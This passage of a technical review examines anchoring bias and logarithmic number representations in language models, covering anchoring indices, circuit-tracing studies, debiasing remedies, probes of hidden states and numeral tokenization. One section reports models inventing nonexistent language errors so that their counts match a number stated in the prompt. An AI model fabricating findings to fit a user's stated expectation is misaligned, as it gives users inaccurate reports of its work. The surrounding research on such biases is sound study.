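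Passing mentions had much less effect on the stronger models. In the two smallest models, passing mentions moved the answers to more than 60% of such questions, compared with only 5% to 15% in GPT-4o and the two reasoning models. Higher-or-lower questions still moved those three models' answers about a third of the time. One likely reason is that such a question contains a hint. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords probably has a reason for choosing that figure, whereas a passing mention of a slot machine has no bearing on a question about pelicans.

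The averages in the table need some caution because Huang and colleagues ignored the direction of each shift, so an answer that moved away from the anchor counts the same as one that moved towards it. Their measure for passing mentions also includes random variation in a model's answers. A model that answers 10 or 20 with equal probability, whatever the prompt mentions, would show an average difference of 37.5% between pairs of answers. The significance test should exclude most such cases, so the shares of anchored questions are more reliable than the average differences.

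### A shifted estimate or a copied number

An index doesn't show how the anchor affected the answers. Suppose that a model simply repeats the anchor with probability c and otherwise answers as it would have done without it. If its usual average is m, its average after an anchor A is

(1 − c) · m + c · A.

The anchoring index is the difference between a model's average answers after a high and a low anchor, divided by the distance between the anchors. If a model copies the anchor in a fraction c of its answers and ignores it in the rest, its index is exactly c. A model that copies the anchor 13% of the time therefore has the same index as one that always moves its estimate 13% of the way towards the anchor, although only the second has changed its estimate in the usual sense.

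This matters for Valencia-Clavijo's results, which compare averages. Valencia-Clavijo first asked the famous question about African countries, then asked what percentage of United Nations members are Asian, South American, English-speaking, French-speaking or in the European Union. Each prompt combined the two kinds of planting. For example, the model read that a spinner had stopped at 65, then had to say whether the true percentage was higher or lower than 65 and guess the percentage. One set of prompts used the original anchors of 10 and 65, and the other used five new pairs, from 15 and 70 to 35 and 90, each also 55 points apart.

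The upward shifts were larger in Gemma 2B and Falcon-RW-1B than in GPT-2, GPT-Neo 125M and Phi-2. Llama 2 7B varied the most, and its average sometimes moved in the opposite direction. With the famous anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across the models was 7.17 points, or an index of about 0.13. The shifts mostly kept their direction when other anchors were used, so memory of the famous pair can't explain all of them.

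An index of 0.13 could come from copying alone. The probabilities of individual answers would help show whether it does. Copying should produce a narrow peak at exactly 10% or 65%, while a changed estimate should also make nearby percentages more likely.

Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the planted number contributed to the scores, using *Banzhaf values*, a method that originated in the analysis of voting power. The study divided each prompt into four parts: the scene, the higher-or-lower question, the request for a guess, and the anchor. The other three parts can be present or absent in eight combinations. For each combination, the study compared the logarithm of an answer's probability with and without the anchor, and then averaged the eight differences:

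β = (1/8) Σ [score with the anchor − score without it]

This makes the result depend less on one wording and shows what the number contributes when other parts of the prompt are missing. In Gemma 2B and Phi-2, the number's average contribution was mostly larger for the high anchor than for the low one, consistent with their higher estimates. In GPT-Neo 125M, it was often smaller for the high anchor, even though the model's estimates usually rose.

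That apparent contradiction probably arises because Valencia-Clavijo averaged β over all 101 possible answers, from 0% to 100%, which removes the information about direction. An anchor that adds 1 to the score of "65%" and subtracts 1 from the score of "10%" raises the estimate but doesn't change the average β. If it adds 1 to every score, the average rises but the estimate doesn't move, because the probabilities are the same once they are scaled to add up to one. Looking at β separately for high and low answers would be more informative.

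### Tracing the anchor through a model

Huang and colleagues used *activation patching* to look for the effect of anchors inside Llama 3.1 8B, which processes text in a stack of layers. This method runs the model once on the normal prompt and once on a corrupted version. It then repeats the corrupted run with the internal values for one token at one layer copied from the normal run. If the original answer comes back, that token mattered at that layer.

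The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer only before the middle layers, and their effect was not clearly larger than that of the words naming the question's subject. The model's first answer of "higher" or "lower" had hardly any effect, which is some evidence against the idea that the model gives an anchored estimate only to stay consistent with that answer. But the test covered one model and ten questions, all chosen because they had shown anchoring.

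In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced the effect in more detail. They turned 100 questions from a collection of anchoring experiments on people into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct answer, a low anchor, a high anchor and values in between. In one example, the correct answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. A sentence about a slot machine, placed before the question, contained one of the anchors. In the control prompt, a string of X's with the same token count replaced the anchor.

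Because the model replied with a single letter, the researchers could read the score of each option directly. They measured the lead of the correct option over the option that matched the anchor:

lead = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option

If the lead is smaller after the anchor than in the control prompt, the anchor option has gained on the correct one. The table shows the change in the lead and the shift in the average answer, as a share of the range of options.

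| Model | Shift, low anchor | Shift, high anchor | Change in lead, low anchor | Change in lead, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | −0.112 | +0.134 | −1.28 | −2.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | −0.141 | +0.202 | −3.69 | −7.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.035 | +0.042 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | −0.063 | +0.023 | −0.78 | −1.41 |

The average answer moved towards the anchor in every case. If the options run from the low anchor to the high anchor, adding the sizes of the two shifts gives a rough anchoring index. This index is 0.34 for the tuned Qwen model and less than 0.1 for both Llama models.

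The lead can change greatly without a comparable change in the answer. A drop of 7.10 divides the odds of the correct option against the anchor option by about 1,200, but the tuned Qwen model's average answer moved by only a fifth of the range. In many questions, the correct option probably started with a huge lead, or a different option was ahead of both. As with offers far from a switch point, a large shift in the scores changes the choice only if the competing options are close enough.

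#### Finding the connections

Owusu and colleagues then treated each model as a network of connected components. Some components, called attention heads, move information between tokens, and others process the information at each token separately. For each connection, the researchers calculated the difference between its signal in the control run and in the anchored run. They multiplied this difference by an estimate of how strongly a change in the signal would affect the lead, and ranked the connections by the result.

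A high rank is only an estimate, so they tested the top-ranked connections together. They ran the control prompt, kept those connections as they were, and gave all the others their values from the anchored run. The share of the anchor's effect on the lead that this undoes is

recovery = (lead with the connections kept − lead in the anchored run) / (lead in the control run − lead in the anchored run).

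For example, if the lead is 5 in the control run, 2 in the anchored run and 4.1 in the test, the recovery is (4.1 − 2)/(5 − 2), or 70%. Averaged over sets of different sizes, the best method for ranking connections recovered more than 91% in every model, while ranking whole components recovered at most 71%. The anchor's effect therefore seems to travel along particular routes through the network rather than depend on a few components that are biased as a whole.

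These routes were concentrated in the early layers in Llama, which agrees with what Huang and colleagues found, but they were mostly in the middle and later layers in Qwen. Anchoring therefore isn't always an early-layer effect.

#### Low and high anchors, base and tuned models

Within each model, low and high anchors affected the answer through much the same connections. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections for one anchor were also in the top 5% for the other. When the researchers used the ranking of connections for low anchors to undo the effect of high anchors, or the reverse, the average recovery was between 93% and 98%. Random sets of connections gave much lower recovery.

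The results were less consistent between a base model and its tuned version. These pairs also shared about 65% of their top connections, but the shared connections didn't always have the same effect. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, the top 5% of connections from its own ranking recovered 92% of the effect, while the top 5% from the tuned model's ranking recovered 29%. In the tuned Llama model, recovery fell from 41% with its own ranking to 17% with the base model's. A method that blocks anchoring in one version of a model may therefore fail in another.

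Copying could explain the shared routes just as well as a single mechanism that pulls the model's estimates towards any number it has just read. The planted number always appeared among the options, so a mechanism that raises the score of any option with a matching number would work for both low and high anchors, without representing whether the number is large or small. The control prompt doesn't rule this out, because its X's match none of the options. A useful variation would be to plant 50 when the nearest option is 49. The score of 49 should still rise if the model responds to the amount, but not if it responds only to a repeated numeral.

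The effect also depended on the number of options. With nine options, low and high anchors both moved the tuned Qwen model's average in the expected direction in 66% of questions. With two options, they did so in only 2%, and the average moved away from the anchor. A yes-or-no offer also has two options, although neither is a number, so an anchor that raises a model's estimate of a price might have a different effect on its decision to accept that price.

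### When a number is worth following

In some prompts the planted number is useful information. Shaikh and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of jellybeans in a hidden jar, mentioned that a friend guesses 750, and offered the options 50, 200, 800 and 1,200. The model chose 800, the closest to the friend's guess. An analysis similar to the Banzhaf method found that 750 had the second-largest influence on that choice, after the option 800. Shaikh and colleagues take this as evidence of anchoring.

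But the model can't see the jar, so a friend's guess may be the best evidence it has. A standard formula for combining an uncertain estimate with an uncertain report shows how much the guess should count. If errors are proportional to the size of the quantity, it is best to work with logarithms:

log(new estimate) = log(old estimate) + w · [log(guess) − log(old estimate)]

w = s² / (s² + f²)

Here s is the uncertainty of the old estimate and f is the typical error of the guess. If s is twice f, then w is 0.8. Someone who first estimated 300 jellybeans should move to about 624 after hearing the friend's guess of 750, so the best option changes from 200 to 800. In this case, a number in the prompt causes a sudden switch that is correct.

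The anchoring index equals the weight w when it is calculated on logarithms. For a number from a slot machine, f is effectively infinite, so the index should be 0. It should also be 0 for someone who already knows the answer, because s is then 0. An index of 0.8 can therefore be reasonable when the number is a friend's guess but plainly wrong when it is random.

We can't tell from the jellybean prompt alone how the model used the friend's guess. The model might have chosen 800 anyway, which we could check by running the prompt without the friend. We would also have to try different guesses to see whether the model's choice changes with them.

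A second prompt from Shaikh and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 counted two r's in "barrier", but correctly answered three when told that a friend insists on four. The wrong number may have pulled the answer up, or the friend's disagreement may have led the models to count again. If the friend insisted on one, a pull towards the number would lower the answer, while a recount should still give three.

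#### Known facts and invented quantities

The formula predicts that an anchor should matter more when a model knows less. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found an extreme version of this in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The median anchoring index was 0 on facts the model knew and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities, such as those concerning made-up commodities. Naming the experiment in the prompt as a study of anchoring made little difference, so the model probably wasn't imitating an effect it recognised.

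Bose points out that following the only number available may be rational. A model would also follow it if it simply copied the number whenever it had no answer of its own. Confidence seems to matter more than accuracy in resisting anchors. Owusu and colleagues describe earlier work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confident but wrong, and remained susceptible when they were accurate but unsure. A model that is sure of a wrong answer has a small s in the formula, so its resistance would follow from its confidence.

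An experimenter can separate anchoring from the use of relevant information by keeping the number the same and changing only its stated source. Jhang (2026) designed such a test in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, for models including OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. One prompt attributes the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and another attributes it to a reliable reference source. The number is either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5.

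Jhang calculates the index from logarithms, so that these two anchors are equally far from the truth. If the true value is 300, the anchors are 450 and 200. A model that answers 330 after the high anchor and 280 after the low one has an index of log(330/280) / log(450/200), or about 0.20. That would be a clear sign of anchoring if the anchors came from the random-number generator, but with the reliable source it could be sensible, or even too low, unless the model already knew the answer.

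#### A stated number of errors

Some models from 2026 follow a number almost completely when the user presents it as a fact. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages with three to seven errors each. Some prompts stated an error count that was two too high, and others stated one that was two too low. The table shows how much the reported number of errors changed between these prompts, whose stated counts differed by four.

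| Model | Change in reported errors | Share of the four-error difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.74 | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.29 | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.61 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.54 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 4% |

GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt stated a number two above the true count, GPT-5.4 reported that number for every passage. Across the GPT and Claude models, 93% to 100% of replies matched that overstated number exactly. A gradual pull towards an anchor would produce more answers between the model's own count and the stated one, so copying or obedience explains the results better.

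Yang likewise notes that the experiment can't separate anchoring from imitation or instruction-following. A user who states the number of errors may well know it, so a model has some reason to trust that figure, but not to invent errors to reach it. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt stated six, it listed the same error and five false ones, including four nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks.

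The Gemini models reported too few errors under every prompt. This general tendency could have hidden the effect of the stated number, so the small changes in their answers don't show that they judged the passages more independently.

### Warnings, reasoning and other remedies

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models. The table shows the share of all questions that still counted as anchored.

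| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Ask the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Give it background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Let it revise its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Train it further on unbiased answers | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Have it set a standard before it answers | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Most of these remedies had no clear benefit, since a difference of a few percentage points amounts to only a few questions. A method that adjusts the final predictions by comparing them with those of an earlier layer didn't help much either. The largest improvement came from having Llama 3.1 8B set a standard for its answer and then reason from it, which reduced the share of anchored answers to higher-or-lower questions from 38% to 19%. This also helped Qwen2.5 7B with those questions, but raised its share of anchored answers from 35% to 50% when the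 number was only mentioned in passing.

Giving Llama background knowledge raised the share of passing mentions of a number that changed its answer from 29% to 62%, even though such knowledge might be expected to help by making a model less uncertain. The added facts may have contained numbers that acted as further anchors, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

#### Naming the bias

Zaynab Shahid's *Cognitive Mirrors* (October 2026) tested a warning that named anchoring bias, defined it and told the model to resist it, according to Everything-PR's *AI Bias Warnings* (2026). Three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B, answered ten anchoring questions with and without the warning. Without it, estimates given after high anchors were 1.9 times as large as those given after low anchors. With it, they were 1.6 times as large.

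With the warning, the effect was about a quarter smaller on a logarithmic scale. With only ten questions, a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.15), but the test was also too small to rule out a useful reduction. The article's conclusion that the warning barely helped is therefore uncertain. Jhang cites a less encouraging result from Lou and Sun, who found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt told them to ignore the number.

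#### More reasoning

In the study by Huang and colleagues, the two reasoning models were anchored on the smallest share of questions. They were also much larger than most of the other models, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning reduced anchoring. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor more often in its reasoning on questions where it was anchored. Huang and colleagues suggest that considering other information dilutes the anchor, but the model might equally have mentioned the anchor more often because it was already relying on it.

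*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) made a more direct comparison by asking seven models, including versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, questions about management decisions with and without an anchor. The models chose from a numbered scale, and the anchor moved the average answer towards itself by 16% of the scale's length, or about one and a half options on a scale of eleven. All seven models shifted towards the anchor.

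Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce anchoring. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 are the most informative cases because Kraishan could switch reasoning on and off in the same model. Claude's reasoning averaged about 440 to 620 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 however many it was allowed, so the experiment provides little evidence about long reasoning in that model. The anchoring results also come from only five questions.

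In the waiting-room experiment, by contrast, reasoning greatly reduced the refusals at powers of ten. The models and tasks were different, but the type of question may also matter. A model that reasons about an offer of €10 can set aside its first reaction to the wording. When a model has little else to base an estimate on, it may return to the anchor as it reasons and find a justification for using it.

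Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five questions, but only by 1.5% of the scale, about a tenth of the original effect. The reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057), and anchoring rose in one model, DeepSeek-V3.

Leaving out the number is more dependable than any of these remedies. Yang recommends that prompts for proofreading tests not mention the expected number of errors. An experimenter who measures prices can also leave out figures that have no bearing on the offer. If a figure has to stay, the experimenter can run the whole schedule of offers twice, once with a low figure and once with a high one, and report how far the switch point moves.

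## Log-compressed number representations and what they predict

Equal increases in a reward may affect a language model unequally, even when the prompt contains no stray number. People tend to treat the difference between 10 and 20 as larger than the difference between 110 and 120, and several studies have found that language models represent numbers in a similarly compressed way. If so, a few extra euros could change a model's choice when the reward is small but not when it is large.

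### Weber's law in people

According to Weber's law, which dates from the nineteenth century, the smallest change a person can notice grows in proportion to the quantity itself:

ΔS / S = k

Here S is the quantity, ΔS is the smallest noticeable change and k is the *Weber fraction*. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can just tell 12 dots from 10, but needs 120 to notice a difference from 100. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) gives 0.10 to 0.25 as the human range for numbers. Similarly, people take longer to say which of two written digits is larger when the digits are close in value.

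A logarithmic number line would explain the law. Suppose that the mind places a number n at the position ln(n), with the same amount of blur everywhere. Two numbers are then distinguishable when

ln(n₂) − ln(n₁) = ln(n₂/n₁)

exceeds some fixed amount, so only their ratio matters. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, summarise the evidence for such a line. Young children and adults with little schooling tend to space numbers logarithmically when they place them on a line. Schooling makes the spacing more even, but the compression persists when people estimate or deal with large numbers.

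### Reading a magnitude from hidden states

A hidden state is a long list of numbers, with 4,096 entries in Llama 3 8B. To look for a magnitude in it, researchers often use a *linear probe*, which gives every entry a weight and adds up the results:

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + c

They choose the weights and the constant c to fit known numbers in some prompts, and then test the probe on others.

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) used linear probes to estimate the values of numbers in addition problems, where the numbers had 2 to 10 digits. In Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, the estimates correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, but fewer than half came within 1% of them. A more flexible, non-linear probe did no better.

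Probes in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) were similarly imprecise. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the probe's estimates was no better than guessing which was larger. Yet the models compared numbers in the same notation without error, so they must have more exact information about a numeral than this estimate of its size. Such an imprecise estimate could hardly single out €10, so it is unlikely to explain a notch there.

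### A number line in six models

A probe finds whatever scale it is trained to find, so AlQuabeh and colleagues examined the spacing of numbers without assuming a scale. They tested six open models with up to 8 billion parameters on the numbers from 1 to 20 and on groups of forty numbers around higher powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. Each prompt showed a few numbers set equal to themselves, then a new number followed by an equals sign. The researchers recorded the hidden state at that last sign.

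They projected the hidden states onto a single line in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the hidden states vary most, without using the number each one belongs to. Partial least squares (PLS) finds a direction that tracks the numbers' values.

To measure compression, they estimated the factor by which the distance between neighbouring groups grows with each tenfold increase in the numbers. This factor is 1 on a logarithmic line, where every tenfold increase covers the same distance, and 10 on an evenly spaced line. A factor below 1 means stronger compression than a logarithm. The last column shows how well the PCA line keeps the numbers in order, where 1 is perfect.

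| Model | Growth factor, PCA | Growth factor, PLS | Order, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 1.93 | 0.93 |

With PCA, the spacing of numbers in all six models is close to logarithmic or even more compressed, although the numbers are barely in order in Llama 3.1 8B. PLS gives more even spacing, probably because it is fitted to the raw values and so favours directions in which the largest numbers lie far apart. Mistral's figure of 14.87 is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 8.28.

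The PCA line accounts for only 31% to 60% of the variation in the hidden states. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, report that principal components account for less than 40% of the variation in other models' number representations.

A more serious difficulty is that a model representing only the number of digits would also look logarithmic in this test. Numbers from 1 to 20 average 1.55 digits, those from 81 to 120 average 2.53, and those from 981 to 1,020 average 3.53. The groups are therefore almost equally far apart in average length, which gives a growth factor close to 1.

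AlQuabeh and colleagues tried to rule out an effect of length by repeating the test with random strings of letters. In most models, the letter strings formed a less orderly line than the numbers did, but in Pythia their growth factor (0.53) and order score (0.89) were nearly the same as those for numbers. The difference between size and length matters for sudden flips because a digit count jumps at 10 and 100, while a logarithm rises smoothly.

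### Comparing every pair of numbers

Cacioli's study uses *representational similarity analysis* to separate a number's size from its length. The method measures the distance between the hidden states of every pair of numbers, ranks the pairs by distance, and checks which formula gives the most similar ranking. It doesn't need a probe or require the numbers to lie along a single line.

On an evenly spaced scale, 500 and 700 are much further apart than 1 and 10, with a difference of 200 against 9. On a logarithmic scale, 1 and 10 are further apart, because ln(10/1) is 2.30 and ln(700/500) is 0.34. If the hidden states of 1 and 10 are further apart than those of 500 and 700, this is evidence for a logarithmic representation.

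Cacioli compared all 325 pairs of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, averaging each number's hidden state over five sentences. The main tests covered the later half of the layers in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The logarithmic formula fitted better than even spacing at every one of these layers in both models. At Llama's best layers, the formula's ranking of the pairs had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the model's, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for even spacing. The logarithmic formula also fitted better in Qwen2.5 7B, which was added later, though the fit was somewhat weaker than in the other two models.

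The logarithm of the number explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distances after controlling for the number of digits, and the number of digits explained 8% to 15% after controlling for the logarithm. So the distances depend mainly on size, with some extra distance between numbers of different lengths.

Cacioli's choice of numbers limits what we can conclude about 10 and 100. Above 9, Cacioli used only multiples of five: 10, 15, the other multiples of ten up to 100, and then 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. We can't tell from a smooth curve through these numbers whether 100 is out of line with 99 and 101. The groups in the earlier study did include such neighbours, but AlQuabeh and colleagues averaged each group before they measured the spacing.

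#### An apparent conflict with linear probes

Cacioli presents these results as settling a disagreement with Zhu and colleagues, whose probe results had supposedly supported a linear scale. Cacioli proposes that a linear probe can still recover the values because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches. AlQuabeh and colleagues make a similar argument.

However, Zhu and colleagues trained their probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number, not the number itself. "Linearly" in their title means that the probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's values, not that 10, 20 and 30 are equally far apart. Their results are therefore compatible with a logarithmic scale. The proposed reconciliation would also fit their experiment poorly, because a logarithmic curve is far from straight between 10 and 10 billion.

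### Which layers affect the answer

A model could have an orderly number line that doesn't affect its behavior. Cacioli tested for an effect by pushing hidden states along the direction of increasing magnitude while a model decided which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Cacioli then compared the change in the answer's probability with the change caused by equally large pushes in random directions.

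In Llama, a push at layer 5 had about four times the effect of a random push, but at layer 23, where the distances fit the logarithm best, it had only 1.2 times the effect. Cacioli concludes that early layers use magnitude for the comparison and late layers don't. The contrast is much weaker in Mistral, where the ratios were 2.9 at layer 13 and 2.3 at layer 22. Llama's effect at layer 5 was also small, at 2.8 percentage points. Cacioli found the direction of the push with a probe that had thousands of weights and only 26 numbers to fit, which means that many other directions would have fitted equally well.

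Other studies found effects in the middle layers. When Zhu and colleagues pushed the hidden states of Mistral 7B towards a larger answer to an addition problem at layers 14 to 19 of 32, the model gave a larger sum 73% of the time. In one case its answer rose from 6,455 to 12,515. However, they targeted the answer, not the numbers in the question.

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of how Qwen2.5 7B picks the larger of two two-digit numbers. The hidden states of the numbers lie along a curve, but changing a single direction at layer 13 of 28 often changed which number the model picked. One component at layer 14 then copies information about the first number to the position of the second. Neurons in layers 14 and 15 compare the numbers, some only within a limited range, and later neurons combine these partial results.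 Layers beyond the early ones therefore matter too, at least for this model and task.

Even when a model's hidden states represent numbers logarithmically, its comparisons don't always follow Weber's law. Cacioli estimated a Weber fraction of 0.20 for Llama, within the human range, but 0.53 for Mistral, whose accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the numbers. On plain digits, Llama was right 99.9% of the time and Mistral did no better than chance. So any effect of the number line on choices about money needs to be tested in each model.

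The noise in models' number representations may also differ from the noise in people's. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, measured how much a number's hidden state varied between sentences. Along the main magnitude direction in Llama, the spread at 1,000 was about a quarter of the spread at 1. Theories of how people and animals represent magnitude predict that the spread grows in proportion to the number, but on a scale that is already logarithmic, a constant spread is enough to produce Weber's law. The departure from the human pattern is therefore smaller than the paper suggests, though large numbers seem to be represented more precisely than the law requires.

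### What a logarithmic scale predicts for choices

If a model weighs offers on a logarithmic scale, its choice curve is the one used earlier, in which the score gap between accepting and refusing is b · ln(x/x₀) and x₀ is the switch point. The table shows how much an increase in the offer adds to this gap when b = 8.

| Increase in the offer | Change in the logarithm | Change in the score gap |
|---|---|---|
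| €8 to €9 | 0.118 | 0.94 |
| €9 to €10 | 0.105 | 0.84 |
| €10 to €11 | 0.095 | 0.76 |
| €11 to €12 | 0.087 | 0.70 |
| €99 to €100 | 0.010 | 0.08 |
| €100 to €101 | 0.010 | 0.08 |
| €10 to €20 | 0.693 | 5.55 |
| €100 to €200 | 0.693 | 5.55 |

Doubling the offer has the same effect at €10 as at €100, but an extra euro has about a tenth of the effect at €100 that it has at €10. There is no jump at either amount. Going from €9 to €10 has slightly less effect than going from €8 to €9, and slightly more than going from €10 to €11.

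A steeper logarithmic curve doesn't produce a distinct jump at €10. The report's earlier example of a step at €10 added 2 to the score gap, for a total change of 2.84 between €9 and €10. For a logarithmic curve to change that much there, b would have to be about 27. But the gap would then grow by 3.2 between €8 and €9 and by 2.6 between €10 and €11, so the change at €10 would not stand out.

A notch is even harder to explain with log compression. On any scale that keeps amounts in order, €10 lies between €9 and €11. If acceptance rises with the amount on that scale, the acceptance rate at €10 must lie between the other two rates. No such scale, logarithmic or not, can therefore produce a notch by itself, so something else must lower the score at €10 in particular.

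#### Flips that depend on the spacing of the offers

Log compression can still make an ordinary switch look sudden. If an experimenter offers €10, €20, €30 and so on up to €100, the first increase adds 5.5 to the score gap and the last adds only 0.84. A model whose switch point is €14 would go from usually refusing to usually accepting between €10 and €20. The same model with a switch point of €95 would change much more gradually.

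The switch covers the same ratio of amounts in both cases. Acceptance rises from 10% to 90% between €7.60 and €13.20 when the switch point is €10, and would do so between €760 and €1,316 when the switch point is €1,000. Spacing the offers by equal ratios removes this source of apparent jumps. Cedro and colleagues probably spaced their offers this way. If so, compression would not explain why some of their models refused offers at powers of ten.

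The later offers in He and colleagues' work, by contrast, rose from $1 to $25 in 50-cent steps. On a logarithmic scale, the step from $1 to $1.50 is 20 times as large as the step from $24.50 to $25. Sudden flips near the bottom of such a schedule are therefore weak evidence that a particular amount is special.

The pain ratings from 1 to 10 were also evenly spaced. On a logarithmic scale, about 30% of the distance from 1 to 10 lies between 1 and 2, and less than 5% lies between 9 and 10. If compression largely determined where models switch, we might expect many switches between 1 and 2, but none of the five clear switches on the numerical scale fell there. Five switches are far too few to be conclusive, and the models may have treated the ratings as severity labels rather than quantities.

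#### Valuation on a ratio scale

On a logarithmic scale, outside influences also move a switch point in proportion to its size. The general lean towards "yes" described earlier, which lowers a switch point of €10 to €8.80, would lower one of €100 by the same 12%, to €88. If the score depended on the plain number of euros, the lean would lower both switch points by €1.20.

Such a pattern in a model's choices could come from how the model represents numerals or from how it values money. A model could represent €100 and €200 accurately and still treat an extra euro as worth less when the offer is already large, as people often do. Either cause would produce the same choice curve. Telling them apart requires changing the numeral without changing the amount of money, for example by giving the price in cents.

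### Possible sources of a jump on top of the curve

The usual explanation for log compression suggests one way in which round numbers could stand out. Suppose that a system can distinguish only a limited number of levels and uses them all equally often. It then has to give common numbers more room than rare ones. If the frequency of a number n is proportional to 1/n, its position f(n) follows from

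f′(n) ∝ 1/n, and therefore f(n) ∝ ln(n).

Small numbers are much more common than large ones in text. Cacioli counted about 6 million mentions of whole numbers up to 1,000 in web documents and found that the frequency of a number n falls roughly as n to the power of −0.77. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, compared nine base models and found less compression in models whose training text had a flatter distribution of numbers. The less compressed models also compared numbers more accurately. Both findings are correlations, and nobody in these studies trained a model on altered text.

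Real frequencies don't fall smoothly, however. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that round numbers are especially common in training text. If 100 occurred ten times as often as each of its neighbours, a system that gave each number space in proportion to its frequency would place 99 and 101 about five and a half times as far apart as it would without the peak at 100. Raising an offer from €99 to €101 could therefore have an unusually large effect, and the result would be a step because all higher amounts would shift too. It couldn't be a notch, since 100 would still lie between 99 and 101.

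Models may also compare amounts using simple cues rather than a continuous scale. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked open models which of two quantities was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m, and tried to predict the models' preferences from features of the question. In Qwen3 4B, when one length was at most about 1.6 times the other, the exact logarithmic difference between them explained only 2% of the variation in preference, while two cues, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76%.

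A cue of this kind changes abruptly when one number becomes larger than the other. If a model compared each offer with a remembered price of €10, its score could jump just above €10, even if its internal number line were perfectly smooth. Changing the remembered price to €13 should move the jump to €13.

Number representations also contain repeating patterns that a single line can't represent. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2026) found that different families of models represent numbers with very similar sets of waves. A wave that repeats every ten numbers, for example, would give 10, 20 and 30 something in common that 9 and 11 lack. A model could use such a feature to treat round amounts differently, which it couldn't do from a position on a logarithmic line alone. This is only a possible cause of notches, because the paper concerns how models encode numbers,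 not how they choose between offers.

To test whether 100 departs from a logarithmic scale, researchers could record hidden states for every whole number from 90 to 110 and compare the distances between neighbours. A logarithmic scale predicts that these distances shrink by about a fifth over the range, with no break at 100. A larger distance between 99 and 100 would not by itself show an effect of roundness, because the numeral also gains a digit there.

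## Numerals as tokens and the jump in representation at 10 and 100

A number gains a digit at 10 and again at 100. The longer numeral may take up more tokens, and a model may represent it as a different kind of number even when the token count stays the same. Either change could make the model represent €9 and €10 as further apart than a one-euro difference warrants.

### How tokenizers split numerals

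Early tokenizers gave a numeral its own token if it was common enough in text. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that nearly all three-digit multiples of ten had a token in GPT-3's vocabulary, while many other three-digit numbers did not. GPT-3 therefore often received a round number as one token and its neighbours as more than one. Newer tokenizers removed this difference by splitting every numeral according to a fixed rule. The table shows three such rules.

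| Numeral | One token per digit | Groups of up to three from the left | Groups of up to three from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 1 · 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 · 0 · 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1000 | 1 · 0 · 0 · 0 | 100 · 0 | 1 · 000 |
| 1234567 | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 · 6 · 7 | 123 · 456 · 7 | 1 · 234 · 567 |

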